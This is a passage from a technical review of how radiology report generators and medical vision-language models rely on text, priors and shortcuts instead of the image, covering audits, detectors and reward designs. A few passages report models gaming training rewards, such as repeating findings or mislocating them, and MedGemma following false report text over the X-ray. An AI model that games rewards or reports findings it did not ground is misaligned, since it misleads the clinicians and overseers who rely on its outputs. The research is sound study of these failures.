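| RAD-DINO probe | 58.8 | 6.4 | 99.5 | 82.1 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.3 | 33.5 | 94.4 | 76.5 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 60.1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Ignores image |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 51.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 45.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Ignores image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 43.0 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 84.5 | Unstable |

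Of the three systems that did not use the image, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B are text-only baselines that never received it. The third, LLaVA-Med, received the images but answered "yes" almost every time. The RAD-DINO probe, also a baseline, is a simple classifier that uses image features and no language model.

Mistral had the highest CGR, but its premium was −4.0 points because its answers changed slightly more often when the patch covered an irrelevant region than when it covered the relevant one. Gemma's premium was +29.2 points. Mistral's figures come from only 25 cases, because it rarely answered "yes", which is the correct answer to every question with a marked region.

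MedGemma-27B-text came within 5.7 percentage points of Gemma, the most accurate multimodal system, on the questions that both answered. It also outscored MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med, two medical models built to read images. Accuracy on these questions is evidently a poor measure of whether a system uses the X-ray.

### What the revised audit changed

The swap in the June version was flawed because both X-rays carry the same label. A system that read every scan perfectly would give the same answer to both and have a UAR of 100%, as would a system that received no image. Lotfinia and colleagues had expected a system that reads the image to score below 100%. The five image users did, but partly because they gave different answers for patients with the same correct answer.

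A revised version of the paper adds the missing comparison by replacing each X-ray with another patient's X-ray that has the opposite label. A perfect reader would change every answer, and a system without the image would change none. The systems that used the image changed about half of their correct answers. Part of the shortfall comes from false alarms. In a balanced set of 200 cases, these systems answered "yes" for 40% to 49% of patients without the finding. Such a system will often keep its "yes" when a scan without the finding replaces one that shows it, even though it is responding to the image.

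The revision also introduces a measure called the swap specificity premium. For each question, a system sees one replacement X-ray with the finding and one without it, and the premium is

share of "yes" answers with the finding − share of "yes" answers without it

This is the same quantity as d = s − f in the calculation for random swaps. A system that answers from the question alone scores 0, however unbalanced the original questions are. The new swap still replaces everything else in the image, so a system could get a high premium by detecting the drain instead of the pneumothorax.

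The revised audit covers eight systems and 2,548 questions. It leaves out GPT-5 because the team wanted token probabilities and a fixed decoding set-up for every system. Four of the remaining systems use the image, three ignore it and one is unstable. These groups are the same as before, but the team now defines them by the swaps alone.

The revision also explains much of the text-only model's success. MedGemma-27B-text answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present, so it scored 91.8% on the block where every patient had the finding but did no better than chance on a block that included patients without it. On the questions that require the image, every model that used the image scored higher. The 5.7-point gap in the June version therefore depends on its mix of questions and is a poor estimate of what the image contributes.

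One part of the revised audit was closer to report writing. The systems read a sentence, either from a real report or with an error inserted, and judged whether it described the X-ray accurately. Gemma and Qwen did not differ significantly from the text-only model in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to true and false sentences. Both systems used the image to answer questions about single findings, so using the image on simple questions does not guarantee an advantage in checking report sentences.

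The comparison with radiologists changed even more. In June, the text-only model's accuracy did not differ significantly from a radiologist's on 80 cases. The finding was present in all 80, so LLaVA-Med, which always answered "yes", scored 100%. Three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3% on the same cases. On the balanced set of 200, two radiologists scored 82% and 86%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

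A claim about confidence also reversed. The June version reported that systems that used the image were far more confident in their grounded answers, which are correct answers that changed when the evidence was covered. Gemma's confidence averaged 97.5% for grounded answers and 45.6% for the rest. But only 247 of the 1,580 answers in the second group came from questions with a marked region to cover. The other 1,333 were counted as ungrounded without being tested.

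The revised paper compares only answers that went through the test, and it measures confidence as the probability of the answer the system chose. Gemma's average confidence is 97.9% for grounded answers and 99.7% for ungrounded ones, and Qwen's is 82.3% and 93.5%. The new direction makes sense because an answer that was already close to "no" needs less disturbance to change. It also makes CGR harder to interpret. A system that assigns a high probability to a large effusion may keep its answer when the patch leaves a sliver of fluid visible, while a system that only slightly favored "yes" may change its answer, even though both were using the fluid.

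### What remains outside the box

The revised study also measured how much a radiologist can still infer when the marked region is hidden. Two radiologists read the balanced set's 100 X-rays with findings, both with and without the patch. When the patch covered the region they needed, the team asked them to judge from the rest of the image. One radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three multimodal systems that used the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7% of theirs.

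Many of the radiologists' unchanged answers were probably sound, although a strict reading of the definition would count them all as direct shortcuts. The radiologist who changed more answers rated only 50 of the 100 boxes as covering the main location of the finding. On the cases with accurate boxes, the two radiologists changed 62.2% and 24.4% of their correct answers. The patches may also have revealed the answer, because they appeared only on X-rays that showed the finding. A reader who noticed this could have answered "yes" without any other evidence.

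A radiologist may also mark one finding in several places, but the audit covers only one box at a time. In 176 of the 452 cases with boxes, the finding has two or more boxes on the same X-ray. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and the patch covers one side, a good reader should still answer "yes". Merging the boxes for each finding, as Lotfinia and colleagues suggest, would remove this problem, though the larger patches would disturb the image more.

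A changed answer can be as hard to interpret as an unchanged one, as with edema. Fluid in the lungs is usually diffuse, and in the June version radiologists judged that only 6.7% of the edema boxes they reviewed contained all the evidence. When the box was covered, MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 69.7% of its correct answers about edema, the highest rate for any finding. It may have done so because part of the evidence was hidden, and it may also have reacted to a large black rectangle in the middle of the chest. A changed answer is much better evidence of grounding for an enlarged heart, where the radiologists judged every box accurate.

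The control patch accounts for some of the reaction to the rectangle, but its effect depends on where it is placed. Lotfinia and colleagues tested one patch in a corner of the image and another that mirrored the marked region on the other side of the chest. On the balanced set, the multimodal image users kept about 95% of their correct answers with the corner patch and about 90% with the mirrored one. The corner patch is a weak control because it covers little anatomy. The mirrored patch is a fairer match, but it can hide real evidence when a disease affects both lungs. Using the mirrored patch lowered the image users' grounding-specificity premium by 1.9 to 9.7 points, but the premium stayed above zero for all of them.

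The same caution applies to SHOVIR's direct shortcuts. Its boxes may be better or worse than those in the audit, but a finding that stays in a report after occlusion is only a possible shortcut until someone checks what the patch left visible. Having a radiologist read the covered images gives a rough minimum for how many of the remaining findings lack visible evidence. Suppose a generator reports an effusion for 100 patients who have one, and still reports it for 60 of them after the fluid is covered. If a radiologist can still identify the effusion in 25 of the 100 covered images, at least 35 of those 60 reports mention an effusion that the radiologist could not identify.

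### Auditing a report phrase by phrase

SHOVIR and the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues estimate how a model behaves across many patients, and both require hand-drawn boxes. A hospital that receives a generated report has no boxes and wants to know which sentences to distrust. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, propose CLEAR for this purpose, a method that estimates a risk for each phrase in a report without a reference report or access to the generator's internal workings.

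For the phrase "small right pleural effusion", CLEAR works as follows:

1. It splits the report into short clinical phrases that someone could check against the image.
2. A second model proposes the region that the phrase describes, here the base of the right lung. If it finds no region, CLEAR uses the whole image.
3. CLEAR blurs that region and leaves the rest of the image as it was.
4. The generator writes a new report from the blurred image, with the same prompt.
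5. CLEAR finds the phrase in the new report that is closest in meaning to the original one and records how similar they are. It also records other changes, such as whether a negation has appeared.
6. A model that scores how well an image matches a text compares the original phrase with the image before and after the blur.
7. A small risk model combines these measurements into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the phrase is more likely to lack support in the image.

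Steps 5 and 6 supply what Zou and colleagues call response cues and alignment cues. The response cues include negation because a score based on similarity of meaning can miss the most important change. Such a score may rate "small right pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" as close because both contain "pleural effusion", although one would hope to see the second phrase after hiding the fluid.

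As an invented example, suppose the new report contains "no pleural effusion" and the match between image and phrase falls from 0.30 to 0.20, a relative fall of (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30, or about 33%. Both cues suggest that the phrase depended on the blurred region, so CLEAR should give it a low risk. If the phrase survives unchanged and the match falls only to 0.29, the risk should be higher. CLEAR has no fixed rule for judging a phrase by any one cue.

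In the experiments, the chest X-ray system from *MAIRA-2* (2024) proposes the regions. It was trained for this task on images paired with a phrase and one or more boxes. A model trained this way may well propose a box for a phrase that the image doesn't support, and Yang and colleagues' results with black images show how often a model can produce a plausible box from the usual positions of organs. Zou and colleagues therefore use the box only to choose where to test, not as evidence that the phrase is true.

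Blurring avoids the unnatural black rectangle but may remove too little evidence. It easily destroys the thin line that can indicate a collapsed lung, but a large effusion is a smooth, pale area that can look much the same after blurring. The report could then still mention the effusion because the evidence for it is still visible.

### How well CLEAR finds unsupported phrases

Zou and colleagues tested CLEAR on reports and on answers to open-ended questions. They compared it with eight other detectors, including VASE, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies across repeated samples. Their primary measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound phrase. They also reported AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, with hallucinations as the positive cases.

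For reports that MedGemma-4B wrote on MIMIC-CXR, AUROC rose from 76.60% with VASE to 79.75% with CLEAR, and AUPRC rose from 85.10% to 90.23%.

The AUPRC figures look high partly because hallucinations were common. A detector that scores phrases at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of phrases labelled as hallucinations. On MIMIC-CXR reports by another model, Qwen-7B, a simple detector based on average token probability had an AUROC of 52.46%, barely better than chance, but an AUPRC of 73.28%. Most of Qwen-7B's phrases were therefore probably labelled as hallucinations.

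CLEAR's advantage also varied between generators. On MIMIC-CXR, it had the best AUROC for all four generators tested, but its AUPRC for Lingshu-7B was 87.93%, below VASE (88.16%) and a related method, semantic entropy (89.81%). On IU X-Ray, its AUROC for MedGemma was only 0.20 points above VASE's.

A larger difficulty is that the labels, like text-based rewards, do not distinguish a correct guess from a correct statement based on the scan. Two language models compared each generated response with the reference text, and Zou and colleagues kept the labels on which both agreed. The experiment shows that CLEAR's cues help to predict which phrases are wrong, but it does not test whether CLEAR can identify phrases that the generator guessed correctly.

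Zou and colleagues also made a controlled set of 200 phrases. Half are statements that the reference supports, and the other half are the same statements with one clinical detail changed, such as the side of the body or the severity. Two clinicians reviewed the labels. On the report-generation part of this set, CLEAR's AUROC was 80.10%, compared with 76.69% for the best competing method. The pairs reduce the chance that a detector succeeds by recognising suspicious wording. But the phrases come from references and deliberate edits, so the labels again mark whether a statement is true, not how a generator arrived at it.

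### Findings that should not change

Covering or blurring a region works best for testing a positive finding in a definite place. A correct statement that a finding is absent should usually remain in the report after blurring. For example, blurring part of a healthy lung does not create a pneumothorax, so a generator that uses the whole lung image and one that writes "no pneumothorax" for every patient may both repeat the phrase. Diffuse findings cause a similar problem because a local blur leaves most of the evidence visible.

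Zou and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is one reason CLEAR combines several cues. Its response cues include whether the phrase affirms a finding, so the risk model can treat a persistent "no pneumothorax" differently from a persistent "small right pleural effusion". In their ablation on report generation, the average AUROC was 70.87% with the response cues alone and 65.46% with the alignment cues alone, and combining the two improved the results. But knowing that a phrase is negative mostly helps to estimate how often such phrases are wrong, and the blur still provides little information about why the generator wrote a particular one.

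To test a true negative statement, the experimenter has to add evidence of the finding instead of removing it. The opposite-label swap does this crudely by replacing the whole X-ray of a patient without the finding with one from a patient who has it. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest a more precise version that uses X-rays edited to differ only in that finding. A generator whose "no pneumothorax" depends on the scan should drop the phrase when the edit adds a pneumothorax. The editing software would have to change nothing else in the image, because the generator might respond to any other change.

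## September 2026: Separating what an earlier report contributes from what the scans contribute

Many scans are follow-ups, and radiologists usually read them alongside the previous examination. Some recent generators also receive that examination. The prompt in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) supplies the patient's previous chest X-ray and its reported findings, when they exist, and asks for a thorough comparison. An earlier report is useful evidence, but much of what it describes will still be true, so a generator can write an accurate follow-up report by copying from it while making little use of the new scan.

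An experimenter has to vary the scans and the earlier report separately to find out how much each contributes. Patel and Liu did this for brain MRI, but researchers first noticed the influence of earlier examinations in generators that had never received one.

### Comparisons with examinations the generator never received

*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) gives examples from three chest X-ray systems that had no earlier X-ray to compare with. R2Gen described the outline of the heart as "stable", M² Trans wrote that other outlines in the chest were "unchanged", and CXR-RePaiR wrote that an enlargement of the heart "may have progressed".

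The generators had learned these references to earlier scans from their training reports. Ramesh and colleagues searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "again", and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. This figure is somewhat too high because the keyword "change" also matches phrases like "degenerative changes", but "unchanged" alone occurs in 28.5% of reports.

A radiologist who writes "unchanged" has seen the previous X-ray, but a generator trained on single images has to predict the word without it. The current image may suggest that earlier X-rays exist, since a patient with several tubes has probably had others recently, but it cannot show what they looked like. The model can therefore do no better than match how often the word occurs. If 60% of training reports continue "the heart size is" with "unchanged", whatever the image shows, the model learns to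 give the word a probability of 60%. With greedy decoding, it will then write "unchanged" for every patient instead of 60% of them.

Two years later, Wang, Sun and colleagues gave the problem a broader name, "input-agnostic hallucinations", in *LLM-RG4*. The term covers anything in a report that the generator could not have inferred from its input, including earlier procedures, views it did not receive and conversations with the referring doctor. The team trained a classifier, DiscBERT, to detect such content and ran it on reports that six open systems had written, each from a single frontal X-ray. It flagged between 54.9% (CheXagent) and 91.7% (R2GenGPT) of each system's reports. It also flagged 88.5% of the radiologists' reports, although the radiologists had access to the information. Most of the generators had learned to mention such information about as often as the radiologists did.

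Both teams tried to fix the problem by changing the training reports. Ramesh and colleagues trained a model to delete words that refer to earlier examinations, which reduced the number of such keywords in MIMIC-CXR from 259,376 to 82,074. Deletion removes the false comparison, but if "unchanged left-sided opacity" becomes "left-sided opacity", the generator may still have guessed the opacity. Some sentences also lose their meaning. The people who edited the test reports had to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart, because "stable" doesn't indicate whether the size is normal.

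Wang and colleagues instead rewrote the reports to fit four kinds of input, with or without a side view and with or without an earlier report. A language model revised each report until DiscBERT accepted it or three rounds had passed. Among training reports for examinations with a single view and no earlier study, 39.9% still mentioned a comparison, so selecting only those examinations would not have been enough. LLM-RG4, trained on the rewritten data, produced input-agnostic content in 1.5% of its reports. An older generator, CXRMate, reached 1.0% after retraining on the same data, so the improvement probably came more from the data than from LLM-RG4's design.

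These low rates show that a generator has stopped mentioning examinations it never received, but not that its comparisons are right when it does receive an earlier report. If the prompt mentions an effusion, "unchanged effusion" is no longer input-agnostic, even if the new scan shows that the fluid has gone. The original problem also persists. In a small clinician review in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), 8 of 22 cases contained an unsupported comparison with an earlier examination.

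### BrainDiff's two-by-two experiment

BrainDiff takes two MRI studies of a patient's brain and the radiologist's report on the earlier one, and writes a report on what has changed. Patel and Liu trained and tested it on 14,642 pairs of studies, taken a median of 212 days apart. They split the data by patient, and 1,444 pairs were usable for testing.

They ran the same trained model on these pairs under four conditions, with the earlier report either present or withheld and with either the patient's own scans or another patient's. The earlier report was withheld 30% of the time during training, so the model had already been trained on inputs without it. The table gives RadGraph F1 scores.

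| | Patient's own scans | Another patient's scans | Effect of the correct scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report present | 0.3837 | 0.3450 | +0.0387 |
| Earlier report withheld | 0.2600 | 0.2057 | +0.0544 |
| Effect of the earlier report | +0.1236 | +0.1393 | |

BrainDiff uses its scans, since the correct ones raised the score both with and without the earlier report. With the report present, the 95% interval for this gain was 0.0324 to 0.0449. But adding the earlier report to the correct scans raised the score by 0.1236, about three times as much as correcting the scans did when the report was already there.

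The image effect was 0.0157 larger without the earlier report, and the interval for this difference excludes zero. This is probably because the two sources overlap. If an old stroke is visible on the scans and the earlier report mentions it, the model needs only one of them to write about the stroke.

### What makes up a score of 0.3837

A paper would normally report only the 0.3837 that BrainDiff achieved with both inputs. Patel and Liu divide it into three parts:

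0.3837 = 0.2471 + 0.0979 + 0.0387

- The score floor, one patient's reference report scored against another's, is 0.2471, or 64% of the total.
- The earlier report contributes 0.0979, or 26%. This is how far BrainDiff exceeded the floor with the earlier report and the wrong scans (0.3450 − 0.2471).
- The scans contribute 0.0387, or 10%. This is the image effect with the earlier report present (0.3837 − 0.3450).

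These reference reports resemble one another, which can raise the score of every system tested on them. A small difference in raw scores can therefore reflect a large difference in how much information the systems have about the patient.

A system can still score below the floor. A perfect generator given another patient's scans and no earlier report would write that other patient's reference and score about 0.2471. BrainDiff scored 0.2057 in the same condition because its reports are imperfect even for the scans it receives. A system can also fall below the floor because it writes in a different style. Anthropic's Opus 5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.2083 on 64 of the test pairs, using eight flat slices from each MRI sequence. Its BLEU-4 was 0.0436, compared with 0.2281 for BrainDiff on the full test set, so at least part of its low score probably reflects its wording.

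The percentages therefore depend on the starting point. The scans account for 10% of the whole score but 28% of the part above the floor. BrainDiff scores 0.2057 without the right scans or the earlier report, and the two inputs together add 0.1780. The scans account for 22% of this gain if the report is added first and 31% if the scans are added first, because the first input is credited with any information the two share. These percentages all describe the same results, so the image effect of 0.0387 is safer to quote than any of them.

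The measured image effect also depends on how the experimenter removes the scans. When Patel and Liu kept the earlier report and set the image tokens to zero, BrainDiff scored 0.3217. Comparing against that score would have put the image effect at 0.0620, 60% higher than the estimate from swapping scans. They preferred swapping because BrainDiff's training had not included zeroed tokens.

### References written by a language model

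The reference reports are the main weakness of the experiment. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, synthesised each one from the radiologist-written reports on the two studies, and BrainDiff receives one of those reports in its prompt.

Suppose the earlier report mentions an old stroke in the left cerebellum, and GPT-5.4 carries this over into the reference as "unchanged". BrainDiff can copy this finding from its prompt and earn credit for the entity and its location without using the scans. A radiologist writing the second report might not have mentioned the stroke. The synthesis therefore tends to inflate the earlier report's contribution.

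Patel and Liu used the synthesis procedure to combine the real earlier report with a report on the newer study from NeuroVFM, the single-study system that supplied BrainDiff's initial weights. The result scored 0.3614, close to BrainDiff's 0.3837 and far above the 0.2600 that BrainDiff scored with both sets of scans but no earlier report. This suggests that a system can gain a great deal from having the earlier report and writing in the references' style, even if it never compares the two sets of scans.

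Patel and Liu compared 64 of the references with the original reports and found that 62 described the change faithfully, while the other two left something out. This suggests that the references are accurate, but an accurate reference can still repeat the earlier report. They also rescored both systems' conclusions against the Impression sections that radiologists had written for 1,297 of the second studies, and BrainDiff still scored higher than NeuroVFM (0.0961 versus 0.0885). This supports the ranking of the two systems, but it does not show how much of the score would come from the scans and how much from the earlier report if radiologists had written the references.

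The image effect is less exposed to this problem, because text copied from the earlier report raises the score by about the same amount with either set of scans and so largely cancels out. The references can still make the effect look small, because the more of a reference comes from the earlier report, the less of it depends on the new scan.

The image effect also appeared in BIND, an independent collection from several hospitals. On 800 BIND pairs, BrainDiff scored 0.3506 without further training, and the correct scans contributed 0.0444. Patel and Liu suggest that this contribution rose from 0.0387 because BIND's differently formatted reports were harder to use as a shortcut, but they did not test this, and the increase is small enough to be chance. The replication makes it less likely that the image effect is peculiar to one hospital's data. It does not remove the doubt about the earlier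 report's share, because the BIND references came from the same synthesis procedure.

### Answers that stay with the report

Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, ran a similar experiment on question answering. They asked MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model from Google, 14 yes-or-no questions about a chest X-ray, then replaced the X-ray and asked them again. The test covered 3,199 cases from 293 MIMIC-CXR patients, or 44,786 pairs of answers.

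The text in the prompt was the radiologist's report on the original X-ray, not on an earlier one, so it often contained the answer. Swapping the image changed 4.26% of the answers when the prompt included this report and 20.94% when it did not, a difference of 16.7 percentage points (95% interval 15.6 to 17.7). The report also made answers much less sensitive to the image in three models from two other families.

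In 3,180 of the 3,199 cases, the replacement X-ray came from another examination of the same patient, and the label for the finding in question changed in only 9,347 of the 44,786 trials (20.9%). A model that read every X-ray correctly would therefore have changed about a fifth of its answers. Without the report, MedGemma was not reading the X-rays correctly, even though it happened to change its answers at about that rate. It answered "yes" at least 97.8% of the time for five of the 14 questions, and its balanced accuracy over all the questions was 0.665.

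The few answers the model changed with the report present did not track changes in the findings either. Under a slightly different prompt, the model changed 4.30% of its answers when the label had changed and 4.81% when it had not. The labels come from reports, so some will be wrong about the image, but a model responding to the findings should still have changed more answers when the label had changed.

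Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also altered the text, in a smaller version of the test with one question per case.

| Text in the prompt | Answers that changed with the image |
|---|---|
| Full report | 1.4% |
| One sentence stating the answer | 3.1% |
| Standard clinical phrases | 7.1% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 8.2% |
| No report | 10.3% |
| Report without the sentences about the finding | 11.6% |

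A single sentence containing the answer had most of the effect of a full report, while a report without the relevant sentences had none. The model's answers evidently stayed the same because the text answered the question, and the length of the prompt explains little. When the team replaced the relevant sentences with ones that stated the opposite, accuracy against the original labels fell to 4.3%. The model followed the false text almost every time, even though it was also given the correct X-ray.

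The team points out that relying on the report may be reasonable, since it is an expert's reading of the image and a model that reads X-rays poorly will usually do better to trust it. Balanced accuracy was 0.770 with the report alone and 0.717 with the report and the image. The labels used for scoring were themselves taken from reports, so these scores cannot show that the image misled the model, but they do show why ignoring the image could improve the model's score. The model's response to a warning that the report might be wrong or might not describe the image is harder to defend. With the warning, 1.50% of answers changed with the image, compared with 1.22% without the warning.

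### The case for giving generators more context

Radiologists have good reason to use the patient's history. Some statements, such as "the mass has grown", require an earlier examination. The reason for the referral also determines what a useful report should discuss. In one example from *PriorRG* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the clinician had ordered the X-ray after placing a feeding tube, and both the radiologist and the generator focused on the tube. Without the referral, a generator might have produced a correct report that didn't answer the clinician's question.

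Training with context can also reduce invented comparisons with earlier studies. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one version of MedGemma-4B on single images and another on images with any available context, including earlier studies. They tested both without context and searched the reports for 33 words and phrases such as "new" and "unchanged". At least one appeared in 22.9% of the first version's findings sections and 10.7% of the second's, and in 43.8% and 25.8% of their impressions, respectively. Some of these words can be used without implying a comparison, but the decline suggests that the second version had learned to make comparisons mainly when it was given an earlier study.

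Scores also improved with context. Kang and colleagues trained three systems with and without it and used an F1 score from 0 to 100 to measure how well the findings in the systems' structured reports agreed with the references.

| System | Findings section, without → with context | Impression, without → with context |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-3B | 41.7 → 43.1 | 54.3 → 55.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 40.2 → 43.4 | 52.7 → 57.1 |
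| Lingshu-7B | 38.7 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 57.0 |

"Context" included additional views of the chest, the reason for the referral, the imaging technique and earlier studies, except for CheXagent's impressions, where it was only the reason for the referral. Earlier studies were not the main source of the gain in findings. When Kang and colleagues added the components to MedGemma one at a time, the technique raised the findings score by 1.2 points, and the earlier studies, with their comparisons, raised it by 0.3. For impressions, the technique added 0.9 points and the earlier studies 1.2. The size of the gain from technique is surprising, because a note such as "chest single view" contains no information about disease. It may help the model predict what kind of report the radiologist wrote.

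PriorRG's results also suggest that context helps a generator predict the wording. Its inputs are the current X-ray, the previous one, the reason for the referral and the patient's history. In the report-writing stage, adding the referral and history raised BLEU-4 by 70%, from 0.102 to 0.173, but raised F1 on clinical labels only from 0.496 to 0.507. Adding the previous X-ray brought the scores to 0.175 and 0.511. Clinical agreement with the references did improve, but much less than the wording scores. Neither paper swapped the scans to test whether context had made its generator less dependent on them.

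### Telling use from copying

Good use of context can lower the image effect. Consider a faint haze at the base of a lung that is twice as common in patients without an effusion as in patients with one. The odds of an effusion after looking at the scan are

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the scan's appearance is with an effusion, divided by how probable it is without one. For the haze, it is 1/2. If 20% of patients have an effusion, the odds before the scan are 0.25, the odds afterwards are 0.125, and the probability is about 11%. Now suppose the earlier report mentions an effusion, and 80% of such patients still have one. The odds go from 4 to 2, and the probability is 67%. A careful reader would come to opposite conclusions about the same haze, and both would be justified.

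Strong evidence in the scan should override the earlier report. If the lung base has a normal appearance that is 50 times as common in patients without an effusion as in patients with one, the odds of an effusion fall from 4 to 0.08, and the probability from 80% to about 7%. A generator that still reports the effusion is copying the earlier report.

| Earlier report | New scan | A generator that copies | A generator that combines both |
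|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Obvious effusion | Effusion, unchanged | Effusion, unchanged |
| Effusion | Faint haze | Effusion, unchanged | Effusion probably still present |
| Effusion | No effusion | Effusion, unchanged | Effusion has resolved |
| No effusion | Obvious effusion | No effusion | New effusion |

The two generators differ clearly only when the new scan contradicts the earlier report, and average scores can hide those cases. In the Modalens data, the labels for two examinations of the same patient agreed on 79% of the questions, even though the team had chosen replacements with a different set of findings where it could. Many of these agreements are findings that were absent both times, but a generator that copied the earlier report would get credit for all of them.

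A better test would start with patients whose earlier report mentions an effusion and who have two later scans, one with the effusion still present and one after it has cleared. The experimenter would keep the earlier report fixed and swap only the new scan. Using scans of the same patient avoids most differences in age and build. If the generator reports an effusion on 95% of the scans that show one and 90% of those that don't, it is mostly copying the earlier report. If the second figure is 15%, it is using the scan, even if it also benefits from the report.

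The experimenter could also keep the scan fixed and edit the earlier report. If the new scan shows an obvious effusion and the experimenter deletes the effusion from the earlier report, the model should still report the effusion but call it "new" instead of "unchanged". MedGemma failed a version of this test when it followed the reversed sentences, although those sentences were presented as describing the current X-ray, which gave the model more reason to rely on them than on an outdated report.

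BrainDiff's results on patients whose condition had changed are harder to interpret. Among the test pairs in which the disease had worsened, BrainDiff described 46% as stable and only 27% as worse. A generator would make this mistake if it copied the earlier report, but also if it could not detect the change. Patel and Liu found that a simple classifier working from the frozen image features could detect disease in a single study with an AUROC of 0.766, but change between two studies with an AUROC of only 0.601. Each image token covers about 16 millimetres of the brain in each dimension, so a small new metastasis may barely affect it. Repeating the two-by-two experiment on patients with large, obvious changes would help separate the two explanations, because poor resolution would not explain missing those changes.

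## 2025 and 2026: Training generators to depend on the image

BrainDiff's image effect of 0.0387 came partly from training steps that Patel and Liu added, which were meant to make it use the scans. Several other teams have also tried to train models so that they cannot do well from text alone. Depending on the method, the training signal includes a measure of how well the report matches the image, the location of each finding, a wrong scan, or a scan with the finding erased. Checking whether any of these methods worked requires a test that changes the image, because a higher report score is not enough to show it.

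### Rewarding reports that match the image

Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, proposed VALOR, which applies two stages of reinforcement learning to a chest X-ray generator. The first stage uses only text-based rewards. For a candidate report o and a reference g, the reward is:

R_text = λ₁ [BLEU-4(o, g) + ROUGE-L(o, g)] + λ₂ BERTScore(o, g)

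The method periodically adds a weighted sum of two clinical scores, CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1. According to Bose and colleagues, adding them at every step makes training unstable.

The second stage brings in the X-ray. A frozen expert model turns the X-ray into a vector F and each candidate report into a vector eᵢ, and the reward follows in three steps:

1. Measure the similarity of report and image, Sᵢ = cos(eᵢ, F).
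2. Rank the z candidates for the same X-ray and convert the ranks into scores, rᵢ = 1 − (rank(Sᵢ) − 1) / (z − 1). The best match gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
3. Mix the two rewards, R = (1 − λ) R_text + λ rᵢ.

This reward uses the scan, but image-text similarity can be high for almost any chest X-ray paired with almost any chest report. Models that match medical images with text typically learn from collections that mix many kinds of image, so they can often pick the right caption just by recognising that the image is a chest X-ray and the text is about a chest. In an invented example, an X-ray has a similarity of 0.42 with its own report, 0.40 with another patient's chest report and 0.10 with a knee report, so only 0.02 of the 0.42 is specific to the patient.

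It helps to write the similarity of image I and report y as a sum:

S(I, y) = a(I) + b(y) + c(I, y)

Here a is how well the image matches reports in general, b is how well the report matches chest X-rays in general, and c is specific to the pair. VALOR ranks reports on the same X-ray, so a(I) is the same for every candidate and has no effect. But b(y) differs between reports. If a typically worded report has a high b, it can rank first for every X-ray, and training will then favour it whatever the scan shows. Ranking also discards the size of the differences, so a candidate that leads by 0.001 gets the same score as one that leads by 0.1.

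Bose and colleagues report gains of about 20% in text quality and 25% in clinical accuracy over baselines and earlier alignment methods. Their evidence for grounding includes attention maps, which show the parts of the X-ray the model weights most heavily. These maps cannot establish that the report would change if those parts of the image changed.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, correct for more of the shared similarity. They trained their generator to hedge uncertain observations with words such as "may", to output a box around the region in question, and then to write a short summary of that region before going on. They call this a revisit. In the last training stage, BiomedCLIP, a model that matches biomedical images with text, scores each revisit:

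r = average over revisits of [ s(b, t) − (1/K) Σₖ s(bₖ, t) ]

In this formula, s(b, t) is the similarity between the region in box b and the summary t, and b₁, …, b_K are random boxes of the same area. Chen and colleagues subtract the average over the random boxes because the general resemblance between chest images and chest text inflates the similarity. If a summary has a similarity of 0.38 with its own box and an average of 0.35 with the random boxes, the reward is 0.03. A vague sentence that matches every part of the X-ray equally well earns nothing, because its similarity with its own box equals the average.

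Part of what remains may reflect anatomy rather than disease. A sentence about the heart should match a box around the heart better than it matches a random box, whether the heart is enlarged or normal. Comparing the box with the same region on other patients' X-rays would remove most of the credit for anatomy and leave that for the finding.

On MIMIC-CXR, UR2-MLLM beat CURV, an earlier generator that also writes out its reasoning, on all five clinical scores. UR2-MLLM's CheXbert F1 was 63.0 when pooled but 14.0 when averaged over labels, so it probably did well on the common labels and badly on the rest. These scores don't show whether the revisits made the text more dependent on the scan.

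### Rewarding correct locations

Another approach is to make the generator point to each region it describes. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL to write a box and a finding for each anatomical region before it writes the report. They used two rewards for this preliminary text:

- The spatial reward is the intersection over union (IoU) of the generated and annotated boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
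- The factual reward is the RadGraph F1 between the generated and annotated findings for that region. The model receives it only if the IoU is above 0.25.

The model could exploit either reward when the team used it alone. With only the spatial reward, it drew accurate boxes but repeated the same finding for different regions. It attached correct findings to the wrong regions when trained with only the factual reward. The table shows the reports' scores.

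| Rewards for the preliminary text | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.36 | 24.74 | 28.85 | 55.22 | 21.18 |
| Factual only | 4.69 | 25.17 | 26.87 | 54.27 | 20.27 |
| Spatial only | 6.63 | 25.27 | 28.46 | 52.30 | 20.68 |
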